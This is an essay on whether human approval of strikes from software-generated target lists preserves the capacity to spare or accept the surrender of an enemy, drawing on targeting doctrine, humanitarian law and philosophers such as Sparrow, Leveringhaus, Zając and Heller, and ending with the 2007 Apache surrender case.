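# Mercy, surrender and the capacity to refrain when humans approve strikes from machine-generated target lists

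## From a machine-generated name to an approved strike

Military targeting is the process by which an armed force decides whom and what to attack, and with which weapon. Some armed forces now use software for part of this process. The software sifts data about large numbers of people and proposes individuals to attack. Each proposal is called a *nomination*, and a human *reviewer* approves or rejects it. Commanders choose whom to attack from the *strike list*, which is the set of nominated or approved people.

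The debate over human-approved strikes from machine-generated target lists grew out of an older one about *autonomous weapons*, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Some critics of those weapons argue that killing an enemy with respect requires someone who could recognize a reason not to kill him, weigh it, and stop the attack because of it. This ability is the *capacity to refrain*, and the critics say machines lack it. An attacker might exercise it when an enemy is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, or might choose to spare someone he may lawfully kill. How the argument applies is much less obvious when a machine supplies the name and a human approves the strike, and the answer depends largely on what happens between the software's output and the explosion.

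### The steps in order

*Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018), the US military's targeting doctrine, is a detailed public account of who does what. It sets out what staffs should do, so it isn't evidence of how carefully anyone did it in a particular war. It also predates most of the current AI tools. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, is a better guide to where those tools enter the sequence.

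Intelligence services gather records of phone use, movements and contacts, which analysts can use to reconstruct a person's *pattern of life*, meaning their ordinary routine. Software then scores people. In the method that Blanchard and Bruun describe, it picks out individuals whose patterns correlate with those of people already under suspicion. A high score therefore measures resemblance, and a person can receive one without anyone having seen them do anything wrong. By this point, engineers and commanders have already made part of the decision by choosing which traits count and how high a score must be before a name goes forward.

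A name that clears the threshold becomes a nomination. (American officers use the word more loosely. They also "nominate" targets that have already passed legal and operational checks, when they want them attacked within a set period.)

Human review comes next, and in the American scheme it is a series of checks by different people. Intelligence staff open a file on the proposed target and add to it until it can support an operational and legal decision. If the risk of misidentifying the target seems high, the commander can choose to ask the intelligence agencies to vet the case, but their doubts do not bind him. A validation board then compares the target with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the force's own orders about when it may fire. Military lawyers advise, and the commander of the joint force then approves, amends or refuses a prioritized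 list. Names can come off the list, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that removing one seemingly isolated target may make the whole list ineffective. Most arguments about AI targeting instead describe a lone reviewer at a screen, who does in one sitting the work this scheme divides among several offices.

The usual worry about this step is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation with too little checking. At worst, the human becomes what Blanchard and Bruun call a passive approver.

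After a target is approved, intelligence and operations staff still have to find him, fix his position and track him, and if they lose him they may have to start again. In Gaza, Israel reportedly used software that alerted operators when mobile phone data indicated that a chosen person had reached a given place, though a phone's location is only indirect evidence of where its owner is.

Specialists then match a weapon to the target, which the Americans call weaponeering, and trained staff estimate the harm to civilians nearby. Under the doctrine, a commander must use judgment and may not decide on those estimates alone. For a planned target, staff may do much of this work before anyone has located him. If a target turns up unexpectedly, they may compress every step and do several at once.

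The last stage is release and impact. An aircrew, drone crew or artillery unit receives the order and fires. Under American doctrine, the final steps for planned targets serve to confirm earlier decisions, and sometimes to change or cancel them, and the work of identifying the target continues throughout the engagement. The strike is harder to stop once the weapon is in the air. Crews can divert some munitions in flight but not others, and the flight may last seconds or minutes.

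### An invented case

The following case is invented and describes no particular army's practice. Software gives a man a high score because his phone use and movements resemble those of known members of an armed group. A reviewer looks at the nomination for 20 seconds and approves it at 1:40 a.m. At 2 a.m. a tracking tool places the man's phone at his home. An operations officer assigns an aircraft and a bomb. The crew drops the bomb, and it hits the house at 2:20.

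A lot could change along the way. The data may be out of date before 1:40 because the man left the group a month ago or gave the phone to his brother. Between approval and location, he may have been anywhere, doing anything. Between 2:00 and 2:20, a neighbor's children may arrive, or the man may fall ill or walk out of the door with his hands up because he has heard the aircraft. The reviewer will know none of this unless somebody keeps watching and tells a person who can still call off the strike.

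Two questions are deliberately left open: whether anybody keeps watching and whether the man really belongs to the group. A defender of the method can reasonably suppose that he does, and that he would have gone out to fight the next morning.

### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

The software in the invented case is a *decision-support system*, which informs or proposes a targeting decision that a human formally makes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) distinguishes such systems fairly clearly from autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper published in October 2025 and updated in March 2026. The ICRC defines a weapon as autonomous if it selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, sensor readings trigger a strike when they match a general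 *target profile*, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. The user does not choose, and probably will not know, exactly whom or what the weapon will hit, or when or where. The weapon does not need to use AI, so a landmine meets the definition.

The paper does not cover decision-support systems, so its conclusions about autonomous weapons do not automatically apply to them. In separate guidance, the ICRC says that a support system may feed information to a weapon without making it autonomous, as long as there is a human decision-maker. Governments have been using a similar test. The provisional wording in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The draft is not yet law. Løvold (2026) reported from Geneva, in *Russia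 and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, that a review conference in November 2026 ended without opening treaty negotiations.

Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision support systems by where each is used in the targeting cycle. Autonomous weapons act only in the execution phase, where they carry out decisions that people made earlier and in general terms ("attack radars of this type in this area"). Staff can use support systems when drawing up lists, tracking a target or assessing damage, and at each point a person has to interpret the output and act on it. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks him unless something intervenes, whereas the same mistake by a support system leads to harm only if a human believes it and acts. Preventing that harm therefore depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the system's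 output.

The same equipment can fall on either side of the line. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system, which has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the selected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. They conclude that classification may have to depend on how a system is used, including who must authorize what, as well as on its hardware. That seems right, and it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the label. Calling the software in the invented case a decision-support system means that a human formally took the decision, but he may have done much or little of the deciding.

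People who accept the distinction still disagree about what it should mean for policy. In a submission to the United Nations, the ICRC said that support systems may help to avoid or reduce civilian harm if appropriately designed and used, and that commanders may use them so long as humans determine whether an attack is lawful. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by the campaign group Article 36, argues, partly on grounds of human dignity, for additional rules that would stop these systems from serving as the primary basis for decisions about life and death.

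### The law that the reviewer applies

Three ideas from international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, come up constantly in what follows.

*Distinction* is the duty to tell combatants from civilians at all times and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. It also protects fighters who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight) through capture, surrender or incapacity. Putting someone on a list does not satisfy this duty. *AJP-3.9*, NATO's targeting doctrine, states that calling a person a "target" does not make it lawful to attack them, and that a legal assessment must come before any engagement.

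*Precautions in attack* are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. He must do everything feasible to verify the target, and to cancel or suspend the strike if he learns that the target is wrong or that the harm to civilians would probably be excessive for the military gain. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The ICRC adds that the attacker must have up-to-date information and keep collecting and analyzing it until launch and, where feasible, during the attack. On that reading, a strike soundly approved at 1:40 could be unlawful at 2:20.

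*Status-based targeting* means attacking people because they belong to an enemy force, whatever they are doing at that moment. In a war between states, soldiers may be attacked on this basis even while eating dinner. This is harder to apply to non-state groups, because their fighters have no formal combatant status. *Who Counts as a Combatant* (2025), a plain-language guide, gives the usual rule that a state may attack members who have a "continuous combat function", roughly a lasting role as fighters, for as long as they have it, whereas civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Gaggioli (2018) explains that an attacker targeting by membership need not prove that the person is taking part in the fighting now, and that a member does not regain protection each time he goes home, as a civilian who fights occasionally would.

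So the man in the invented case gets no immunity from being at home at 2 a.m. if he is a member of the group in the relevant sense. Much therefore depends on what counts as membership. Maddocks, reviewing the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, notes that its indicators of membership range from rank and identity documents to behavior such as following the group's directions or traveling along particular clandestine routes, and worries that this is too broad. Some groups also govern. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting Non-State "Mixed Groups"* uses the example of Hamas, which has run schools and medical services as well as armed brigades. The article argues that membership makes a person targetable only if he belongs to the group's "overall organized armed group", and that otherwise the rule for civilians applies. A score built from contacts and movements could easily fail to distinguish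 the two kinds of member.

Still, software of this sort suits status-based targeting, because the legal test is whether someone belongs to a fighting force, and patterns in old data can be evidence of that. Membership also tends to change slowly, so a reviewer who gets it right at 1:40 will probably still be right at 2:20. But as the ICRC observes, a person who surrenders or is injured can pass from lawful target to protected person within seconds, and last month's phone records will not show it.

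C. Anthony Pfaff, a retired US Army colonel who works on military ethics at the Army War College and opposes a ban on autonomous weapons, discusses the moral side of this in *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons and Decision Support*, published in The Strategy Bridge. He starts from the critics' idea that a killer owes his victim at least reasons that take account of the victim as a person. He argues that humans preserve that respect when they make the decision to kill or act on a support system's output. But he also allows that when a machine takes over some of the deciding, it comes between the two people, "mediating, if not breaking" their relationship. In the invented case, a human spent 20 seconds deciding, and the bomb fell 40 minutes later. Does his approval supply what critics say autonomous weapons lack?

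## Why respect for an enemy might require someone able to spare him

Critics of autonomous weapons rarely set out their argument step by step, and they do not all accept every step. The reconstruction below makes it easier to see where human approval would have to fit.

1. An attacker owes respect even to an enemy whom he may lawfully kill.
2. Respect requires that reasons to spare this enemy could count before the attacker kills him.
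3. Such reasons can count only if someone is able to recognize them and hold fire.
4. So a process that includes nobody with this ability wrongs the enemy, even if he was a lawful target throughout.

Some reasons to spare a man, such as that he is surrendering or unconscious, make it unlawful to kill him. Others leave the killing lawful, and an attacker who acts on them is showing mercy. Critics often switch between the two kinds of reason without saying so, but an objection can refute the argument about mercy without refuting the argument about surrender.

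### Where the steps come from

The idea that an attacker owes something to a man he may kill comes mainly from Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who draws on Thomas Nagel and ultimately on Kant. *No Right To Mercy* (Zając 2020) quotes Sparrow's account of respect, which calls for an "interpersonal relationship" between attacker and target. Pfaff, who takes up the idea in The Strategy Bridge, explains that the two people need not communicate, and that the target need not know anyone is about to attack him. For Pfaff, it is disrespectful to subject a person to an impersonal procedure whose result somebody fixed in advance.

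Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer who served as the United Nations expert on extrajudicial executions, did the most to argue that reasons to spare someone must still count until the last moment. In a 2013 report, which Zając also quotes, he worried about machines that meet the law's minimum standards but cannot rise above them. Three years later, in a passage Heller quotes in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he wrote that a human being should "decide afresh" each time whether to use force. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), he considered the hardest case for his view, in which machines target so well that they could save many lives, and concluded that the rights to life and dignity would still forbid full autonomy. He also observed there, in a passage quoted in *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky,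 2025), that people who may legally use force sometimes don't, because something holds them back.

Peter Asaro reached a similar conclusion in 2012, though he was mostly concerned with what it takes to apply the law at all, whereas Heyns is mostly concerned with people who do better than the law demands. *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2019) summarizes Asaro's argument that the laws of war presuppose human combatants because the rules, unlike those of chess, need interpretation. Before attacking a civilian for taking part in the fighting, someone must judge whether the civilian's actions do enough harm, cause it directly and are designed to help one side against the other. Asaro thinks justice requires a person to consider the evidence, think through other ways of reading it and reach an informed opinion.

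The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti borrow from administrative law, which governs officials, to argue that attackers have a duty to exercise discretion. In a passage Heller quotes, they say a machine's "inner deliberation" only carries out what humans determined beforehand. Pfaff draws on them when he imagines a machine that judges criminal cases. It might weigh far more data than a human judge could, but it could not put itself in the defendant's position and act on a reason it found there that nobody had listed in advance. He thinks human judges can work out what is relevant as they go, and that this leaves room for mercy.

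This is probably the best support for the third step. A designer can program a machine to stop for a white flag, but he can't write a rule for a reason for mercy that he hasn't thought of.

### Leveringhaus's argument from human agency

The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus shares this intuition but doubts that dignity explains it. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), he considers a man who programs a machine to find and kill enemy combatants. The programmer has decided to kill. The machine determines only which combatant dies, and in war that is often a matter of chance anyway. When a gunner fires a mortar shell toward enemy positions, for example, it kills whoever happens to be there. Hardly anyone thinks the gunner has violated the dead man's dignity, so Leveringhaus sees no reason to think the programmer has.

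He instead offers the Argument from Human Agency. Human soldiers can refuse an order, and many in history did not engage the enemy when told to. An autonomous weapon that has selected a target will carry out its programming. So if no human is present when the weapon delivers its payload, nobody can revise the decision to kill. The argument is not about what the attacker owes his target.

One of three challenges Leveringhaus raises to his own view is that enemy combatants have no moral claim against being killed, so it is unclear why it should matter that someone could spare them. He replies that rights are not all that matters morally. Killing is rarely desirable even when it is permissible, and in war a person becomes liable to attack just by being a combatant, often without having done anything. Pity or mercy can then be a good reason to hold fire. This seems right, but if nobody owes the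 target a chance of being spared, then removing that chance may be regrettable without wronging him, and Leveringhaus cannot reach the fourth step.

The next challenge is that the argument comes too late, because modern weapons had already made it hard to revise a decision to kill. During NATO's war over Kosovo, bomber crews flew at 15,000 feet and dropped bombs on coordinates they had received, without seeing the people below. Leveringhaus answers that even these pilots had to decide whether to push the button. An operator who supervises an autonomous system can likewise override it, he argues, whereas a weapon without a supervisor removes human agency altogether. He concedes that in practice an operator's ability to override might be "vanishingly small". If so, he says, autonomous weapons look less special, and many accepted weapons look worse than people assume.

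Leveringhaus accepts that if sparing an enemy is not strictly required, a large enough benefit could outweigh losing the chance to do so. He thinks this loss is hard to justify, and that defenders of autonomous weapons have to show that the weapons save enough lives to outweigh it. For him, unlike for Heyns, evidence that AI targeting reduces casualties could in principle be enough to justify its use.

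Leveringhaus cares about whether someone can go back on the decision to kill. When a human approves a strike, the approval is that decision, so his argument calls for someone who can still reverse it afterwards. In the invented case, that means someone who is still able to act after 1:40. An army could therefore have a reviewer for every target and still have no one able to do this.

### What an attacker owes a lawful target

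Paul Scharre, who wrote a well-known book on autonomous weapons, finds the appeal to dignity "almost bizarre", since armies have never recognized a right to a dignified death in war. He is surely right about how people die, since shells and bayonets kill horribly and nobody ever required otherwise. Pfaff, who quotes him, answers that the complaint was always about how the attacker reached his decision, not how unpleasant the death is.

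The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher distrusts the word "dignity". By Zając's account, he thinks people who call an act an affront to dignity are often just saying more emphatically that it is wrong. On Zając's preferred reading of Birnbacher, a person cannot sensibly say that his dignity was violated but his rights were not. Birnbacher also held that only civilians could complain that autonomous weapons violate their dignity, because soldiers are "part of the game". Zając disagrees, although both men defend the weapons. Attackers may not kill soldiers by treachery, cause them needless suffering or shoot them once they have surrendered, so they owe enemy soldiers something, and the dispute is over how much.

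Zając answers that a soldier owes his enemies only what the laws of war prescribe. He is arguing against the view, which Bonnie Docherty put forward for Human Rights Watch, that a killer must truly understand the value of a life before taking it. Zając doubts that more than a tiny fraction of the soldiers who fought well in just wars ever had this in mind, and nobody could check whether they did. He thinks an enemy has a right to certain treatment, but not to be thought of in a particular way.

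Zając says much the same about a thought experiment by Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser. They suggest that it would be troubling to send a known sociopath into combat even if he followed every rule, because he could not act for moral reasons, and they think the same is true of a machine. Zając suspects this bothers people because they could never really trust the sociopath to keep following the rules. If they could, they would have no reason to ask him to act differently, only to feel differently about what he did.

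This is a good objection to any theory that says a killing is wrong because the killer lacked a certain feeling. It is weaker against the four steps above, which concern what would have happened if a reason to spare the man had appeared. Suppose a court convicts a plainly guilty defendant without letting him speak. The judges may have felt deeply for him, but he still has grounds to complain about how they treated him, because nothing he might have said could have changed the result.

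But Zając has a further argument that is harder to answer. If a process reliably does what the laws of war require, it must already respond to the facts those laws make relevant, so it makes little sense to call it arbitrary. If a machine stopped every time an enemy surrendered or lay unconscious, these reasons to spare him would count even with no person there to recognize them. If engineers can build such a machine, the third step is false where the law already states the reasons to refrain, and the step can apply only to mercy and to reasons nobody foresaw. Zając accepts that the absence of mercy is a genuine objection based on dignity, though he thinks other considerations easily outweigh it. Shany and Shereshevsky, on the other side, admit that a machine able to imitate human restraint would weaken their case.

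In the end Pfaff also gives up the third step. He borrows a principle from the political philosopher Arthur Applbaum that those who follow a rule can claim to act for a person's sake if the rule sometimes leaves him better off and never leaves him worse off. Pfaff reasons that more precise weapons that never kill from rage or fatigue would expose nobody to extra risk, so using them could show respect even when a machine makes every decision. This may well work for civilians, but it is much less convincing for enemy fighters. They are lawful targets, so an attacker who gets better at finding lawful targets puts them in more danger, and a fighter whom a human crew would have spared is worse off.

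Little of Zając's defense applies to the software in the invented case. He defends machines that would detect a surrender and stop. The scoring software does not detect what the man is doing tonight, and its designers may not have intended it to. Even someone who wants the man treated only lawfully, not mercifully, needs a person or device that can detect the relevant facts before the bomb lands.

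### The comparison with ordinary bombing

Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer at the University of Copenhagen, thinks that objections of this sort prove far too much. He first argues that autonomous weapons don't decide anything. They carry out targeting rules that humans gave them, so whenever one fires, a human has decided to kill. Heller points out that even Sparrow admits one could treat the robot as a tool and look for the relationship of respect between the officer who launches it and the people he means to kill.

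Heller then lists methods that armies have used for decades without much protest. A Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range. Infantry use barrage fire to cover an area without aiming at anyone in particular. People who die under a B-52 flying at 25,000 feet are as faceless to its crew as the victims of an autonomous weapon are to the commander who activated it. He adds that most drone killings have been "signature strikes", in which human operators attack men whose names they do not know but who show patterns associated with terrorism. Choosing targets this way is uncomfortably close to machine nomination, even with a human controlling the drone.

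Sharkey, who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, accepts much of this. She concludes that these weapons are not unique in offending against dignity and that campaigners would be wiser not to rely on dignity alone. Leveringhaus says that either all these ways of killing threaten dignity, which would please pacifists, or none do.

One of several ways to resist that choice is to say that respect is partly a matter of convention. Mutilating a corpse causes no pain, yet almost everyone regards it as an insult to the dead man, and sending a machine to kill may have a similar meaning. But the wrong would then depend on how people see a method, and we can conclude little about machine-nominated strikes until we know how people see them.

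In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, a direct reply to Heller, Schwarz and Renic (2025) are concerned that a machine takes over a role which, until now, rested on human judgment. They say critics can hold this view without believing that soldiers are good or that machines decide as humans do. A soldier who fires into a wood without knowing who is there still understands what it is to kill a human being, and can take responsibility for it. They also doubt that torpedoes are a fair comparison, because the systems that worry critics identify targets by much broader criteria and act much more independently.

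They do identify a real difference between a soldier and a machine, but it may not help the man in the wood. If the soldier's understanding could never change what he does, it is just the sort of inner state that Zając thinks no enemy has a right to. That understanding matters to the target if it might lead the soldier to stop.

The international lawyers Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky base their argument on the possibility that a soldier will choose not to attack. The laws of war permit soldiers to attack lawful targets but never oblige them to. A weapon that attacks everyone it lawfully can would always do what the law only permits, and they fear a battlefield where every outcome is settled in advance. A person holding the weapon might spare the target, out of compassion or on a whim. Shany and Shereshevsky treat this freedom to refrain as part of human dignity, for both the soldier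 and his target. Like Leveringhaus, and unlike Heyns, they accept that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh it.

This answers part of Heller's case. A programmer's decision differs from a pilot's because the programmer can no longer change his mind about a particular victim, while the pilot can until he releases the bomb. But this difference doesn't show that the pilot has any real chance of finding a reason to change his mind. Heller quotes Birnbacher, who asks whether an attack by a terror bomber is any less cruel because its commander might in principle be merciful, if the hope that he will be is as futile as with a machine.

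A sensible response is to treat the chance to spare someone as a matter of degree, since it varies a great deal among ordinary weapons. A gun crew whose observer can see the enemy can cease fire when white flags appear, whereas a mine will explode even if the person who triggers it is trying to surrender. If these chances matter, then some conventional attacks are worse than others in this respect, and some are as bad as an autonomous weapon would be. Accepting this would be a fairly modest change to common opinion about bombing, and it would not require thinking that all bombing is forbidden.

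### When a human approves the strike

If some form of the argument holds, any human decision to attack this person might be enough to satisfy it. Alternatively, the human who approves the strike might need to be able, in this case, to notice a reason to spare him and act on it.

Pfaff's claim that acting on a support system's output preserves respect comes close to the more lenient view. But in a note to the same article he describes a more demanding kind of decision, in which the person deciding can identify the range of factors that bear on the harm, understands that he is harming another person, and "considers reasons not to do it". A reviewer could approve a name without doing any of this, so the same strike may preserve respect by the main text's standard but not by the note's.

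Shany and Shereshevsky defend the lenient view more fully. They regard it as an open question how far people defer to military software, but even assuming that reviewers defer a great deal, they see an important difference from autonomous weapons. Presumably a reviewer defers because he believes that the software is better at telling who is a lawful target. Shany and Shereshevsky are concerned with the freedom to spare someone who *is* a lawful target, and a reviewer who trusts a machine about the law still has that freedom. They care about the "formal ability to choose", however much pressure the chooser is under. Courts hold soldiers responsible even though they act under orders, in fear and in front of their friends.

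This answers worries about automation bias quite well. A reviewer who tends to trust the screen can still reject a target, and it would be odd to deny that he has a choice while being willing to convict him of a war crime.

Criminal law treats ignorance differently from pressure, however. It generally excuses people who made an honest mistake about the facts or could not physically have prevented the harm. If criminal responsibility is the model, the reviewer answers for what he knew and could do at 1:40. It doesn't follow that he was able to spare a man who came out with his hands up at 2:19.

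The two authors also create a problem for their argument earlier in the article. They define meaningful human control as an operator's ability to intervene at some point during the engagement, and they expressly exclude what humans do beforehand. By that definition, the reviewer in the invented case contributes no control, so any control must come from the officer who assigns the aircraft or from the crew.

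They also claim that people who face human attackers keep some hope of being spared. This may be true of a soldier facing a rifle. But a man asleep in his house isn't thinking about the reviewer who approved the strike, and he would have no less hope if a machine had approved it. Any complaint he has must be about what could have happened to him.

Schwarz and Renic are pessimistic about approval for a different reason. They cite a press account that a human can approve as many as 80 targets an hour in Project Maven, an American military program that uses AI to help find targets. That leaves 45 seconds for each, and they think approval becomes mechanical at that pace. The figure gives their view some support, but a fast approval can still involve judgment. A reviewer may need only a few seconds to see that a name is wrong, and much depends on what colleagues checked before the case reached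 him.

A deeper problem with the lenient view is that if any human decision satisfied the argument, autonomous weapons would satisfy it too, because, as Heller keeps pointing out, a human decides to launch each of them. The critics would then have nothing left to object to. Defenders of approval can reply that the reviewer approves a strike on a particular man, whereas a programmer approves a whole class of targets. This difference is real and does some good, because the reviewer can consider reasons already in the file at 1:40, such as that the man is a cousin with the same name or that he left the group last spring. But the difference matters only because reviewing one man's case lets facts about him affect the result. The review can't account for facts that never reach the reviewer or that arise after he has finished.

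### General ability and the ability to act here and now

Philosophers who write about free will distinguish between a general ability and the ability to use it in a particular situation. A lifeguard who swims well has the general ability to rescue a drowning child, even when she is asleep or on the bus home. Whether she can rescue a particular child also depends on her circumstances. If the child is hidden behind a sea wall, she may not know that anything is wrong. If someone has locked her in the hut, she may see the child drowning through the window but be unable to get out and help.

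Almost every reviewer has the general ability to spare an enemy. He understands what death is, can feel pity, and knows how to reject a nomination. Critics who say that machines lack the capacity to refrain usually mean this general ability. Human approval looks like a complete answer to these critics because it puts a person with that ability into the process.

The second step of the argument, though, requires that reasons to spare *this* enemy could count before the attacker kills him. They can't count if the attacker has only a general ability to refrain that nobody can use on the night, as with Birnbacher's merciful bomber. Anyone who accepts the second step should therefore want the attacker to have the specific ability. Settling for the general one probably means giving up that step, perhaps for good reasons.

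Two tests follow from asking what a competent human also needs in order to recognize a reason to spare someone, weigh it and stop the attack in a particular case.

- **Information.** Could the facts that give a reason to spare this person reach someone in the process while there is still time to stop the strike?
- **Opportunity.** Would whoever learned of them have the time to weigh them, the authority to act on them and a working means of stopping the attack?

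An enemy can be spared only if someone with the authority to call off the strike learns of a reason to do so while there is still time. A drone operator may see a man raise his hands but have no permission to call off the bomb, while the officer who could call it off may be looking at a list of names. Unless the two can talk to each other quickly enough, nobody is able to spare the man.

Under both tests, the person with this ability can be the reviewer, a pilot or a legal adviser watching the video feed. A machine could help, for example by warning the crew that someone has come out of the house. The tests don't measure whether anyone uses the ability well. A crew that sees a surrender and bombs anyway passes both tests but commits a crime. Likewise, a reviewer with ten minutes, a live picture and the power to refuse has the capacity to refrain even if he clicks "approve" without looking.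 That failure is his fault, and perhaps also the fault of whoever trained him. If the force gives him 20 seconds and no picture, the fault lies mostly with the people who designed the process.

Whether "the human in the loop" can hold fire will often depend on the reason for doing so. A file may contain good evidence that the software has confused two people but none about whether the targeted man is ill tonight. So one has to ask separately about each reason for holding fire, and about each point between the nomination and the explosion.

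Much ordinary bombing will do badly on the same tests. Those who find that unacceptable can weaken the second step, so that attackers must keep open only the chances they could reasonably provide. The Kosovo pilot might then have an excuse that a force would lack if it already had a drone circling over the house but had assigned nobody to watch its pictures. This weaker version seems more plausible than one that condemns every attacker who cannot see his enemy, and it still requires attackers to do more than sign off on a strike.

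## Surrender when the attacker is distant or unseen

Surrender is the simplest reason for holding fire to which we can apply the tests of information and opportunity, because killing a man who has surrendered is a crime, whether or not his attacker is inclined to mercy. But he gains this protection only by doing something his attacker can notice, which is much harder under an aircraft he may not have heard than in front of a rifleman.

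### What an attacker should recognize

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and mostly concerns wars between states. Article 40, the ban on denying quarter, forbids ordering that there shall be no survivors, threatening an enemy with this, or conducting hostilities "on this basis". Article 41 forbids attacks on people who are hors de combat (out of the fight), including anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". Anyone who commits a hostile act or tries to escape loses this protection.

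Some states, including the United States and Israel, never joined the treaty, but customary law binds them too. In the Red Cross study of that law, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck conclude that the ban on denying quarter (Rule 46) applies both in wars between states and in wars against armed groups. *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* (Buchan, 2018) cites the study's Rule 47, which protects people who are hors de combat in both kinds of war.

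Article 41 covers anyone whom the attacker recognizes as hors de combat, and also anyone who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such. The test is what an attacker in that position ought to have noticed, so an attacker who shoots a surrendering man can't excuse himself just by saying that he didn't notice. But a sincere attempt to surrender isn't enough for protection if nobody could reasonably have spotted it.

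If an attacker has no view of the target, whether he should have recognized a surrender depends on what his "circumstances" include. If they include only the fact that he had no camera on the house, he could never be expected to recognize a surrender there, and the law would require less of him the less he looked. If they include a camera that he had and didn't use, he may be at fault for not looking.

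*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a defense of autonomous weapons, comes closer to the first reading. It relies on the "Rendulic Rule", named after a German general tried after the Second World War, under which courts judge a commander on the information reasonably available to him when he acted. Pilots and gunners usually can't hear screams or look at a man before firing, as an infantryman clearing a trench can, so the law expects less of them. The article concludes that a method of attack isn't illegal merely because it makes an enemy's condition hard to judge, but accepts that the standard depends on how readily a fighter could have gathered the information.

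Buchan accepts that a soldier who meets the enemy at speed and at night may reasonably fail to notice an offer of surrender. But he thinks it may be reasonable to expect a commander who has his enemy pinned down to check with night-vision goggles or good binoculars before attacking, provided that checking doesn't compromise the military objective. This seems the better reading, because darkness is a poor excuse for a force with an infrared camera overhead and half an hour to spare.

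The customary rule, Rule 47, is narrower than Additional Protocol I because it protects people "recognized as hors de combat" but leaves out the Protocol's phrase about those who should be recognized as such. In a war against an armed group, where the Protocol usually doesn't apply, a lawyer could try to argue that the omission weakens the protection. Buchan disagrees, and applies the same test of what a reasonable combatant would have discerned to wars between states and wars against armed groups, partly because the duty to take precautions exists in both.

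### What the person surrendering has to do

Buchan's test for an effective surrender has three stages. First, the person must perform a positive act that clearly shows he will take no further part in the fighting. Second, it must be reasonable, in the circumstances, for the enemy to discern the offer. Third, he must submit unconditionally to the enemy's authority, which includes obeying reasonable instructions.

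Armies widely accept that a soldier surrenders by laying down his weapons and raising his hands. They disagree about the white flag, which the United States treats as a request to negotiate. At Goose Green in the Falklands in 1982, some Argentine soldiers raised one, and a British lieutenant and two of his men walked forward to accept what they took to be a surrender. Enemy fire killed all three. One group of Argentines may have been giving up while another, perhaps unaware of the flag, fought on. A retreating soldier has not surrendered, and by the same reasoning, neither has a fighter who goes home for the night.

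Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, identifies three intentions in a person who surrenders. The person intends to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control. He intends the enemy to see this, and he intends to make it so plain that an enemy who failed to see it would be negligent or unreasonable.

Sparrow includes the last of these because surrender is *performative*, meaning that a soldier surrenders by expressing surrender in the right conditions, much as someone makes a promise by saying "I promise". A soldier holding a rifle is a lawful target, but he stops being one when he puts his hands in the air, and nothing else about him needs to change.

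The third intention matches Article 41's "should be recognized" quite closely, and a man at home will find it the hardest to form. He can't make a signal unmistakable to an attacker he doesn't know about. Even if he hears an aircraft, he may not know that it has come for him or which side of the house its camera can see. Sparrow points out that tank crews customarily surrender by turning the turret backward, opening the hatches and standing on or beside the vehicle. A submarine crew surrenders by surfacing and coming out on deck. There seems to be no such custom for surrendering from a bedroom to an aircraft several miles away.

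*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* answers critics who say that only a human can read intentions. It argues that attackers never have to guess whether an enemy intends to surrender, because the law requires the enemy to express that intention clearly, and that machines can already recognize a man who drops his weapon and raises his hands. This is a fair answer when the gesture is conventional and sincere, but it helps less when the gesture is improvised or feigned.

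Pretending to surrender in order to attack is a form of *perfidy*, the crime of abusing an enemy's trust in the laws of war. Sparrow thinks this is why surrender is so hard to recognize. If soldiers often faked surrender, nobody could safely accept a real one, so armies have good reason to punish fakes. A soldier may still sometimes have to judge whether raised hands are a trick. A weapon that stopped for everyone who raised their hands would be easy to fool, because enemy troops could put their hands up when it arrived and go back to their guns when it left.

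The lieutenant at Goose Green had to risk his life to accept a surrender, whereas a drone crew in another country risks at most an aircraft, so it can more easily wait and see. But the crew can't walk over and take a surrendering soldier's rifle. Sparrow notes that if nobody comes to take men prisoner after they surrender to a machine, they would be within their rights to rejoin the war after a reasonable time. Armies that expected this might come to treat all such surrenders as tricks, which he thinks would be disastrous.

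### The Apache case

A surrender to an aircraft led to a well-known dispute about whether an enemy can surrender when no one is able to take him prisoner. On February 22, 2007, near Baghdad, the crew of a US Apache helicopter attacked men who had reportedly taken part in a mortar attack. The account comes from a US military log that WikiLeaks published in 2010. Channel 4 News, which had early access to the files, could not independently verify them. In its statement at the time, the Pentagon condemned the leak but did not call the records false.

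According to the log, the men got into a dump truck, the helicopter fired, and they "came out wanting to surrender". The crew then received clearance to attack the truck, and the log records a military lawyer's advice that the men "can not surrender to aircraft and are still valid targets". A missile missed, and the men ran into a shack. Headquarters approved another attack, and the crew destroyed the shack and killed both men.

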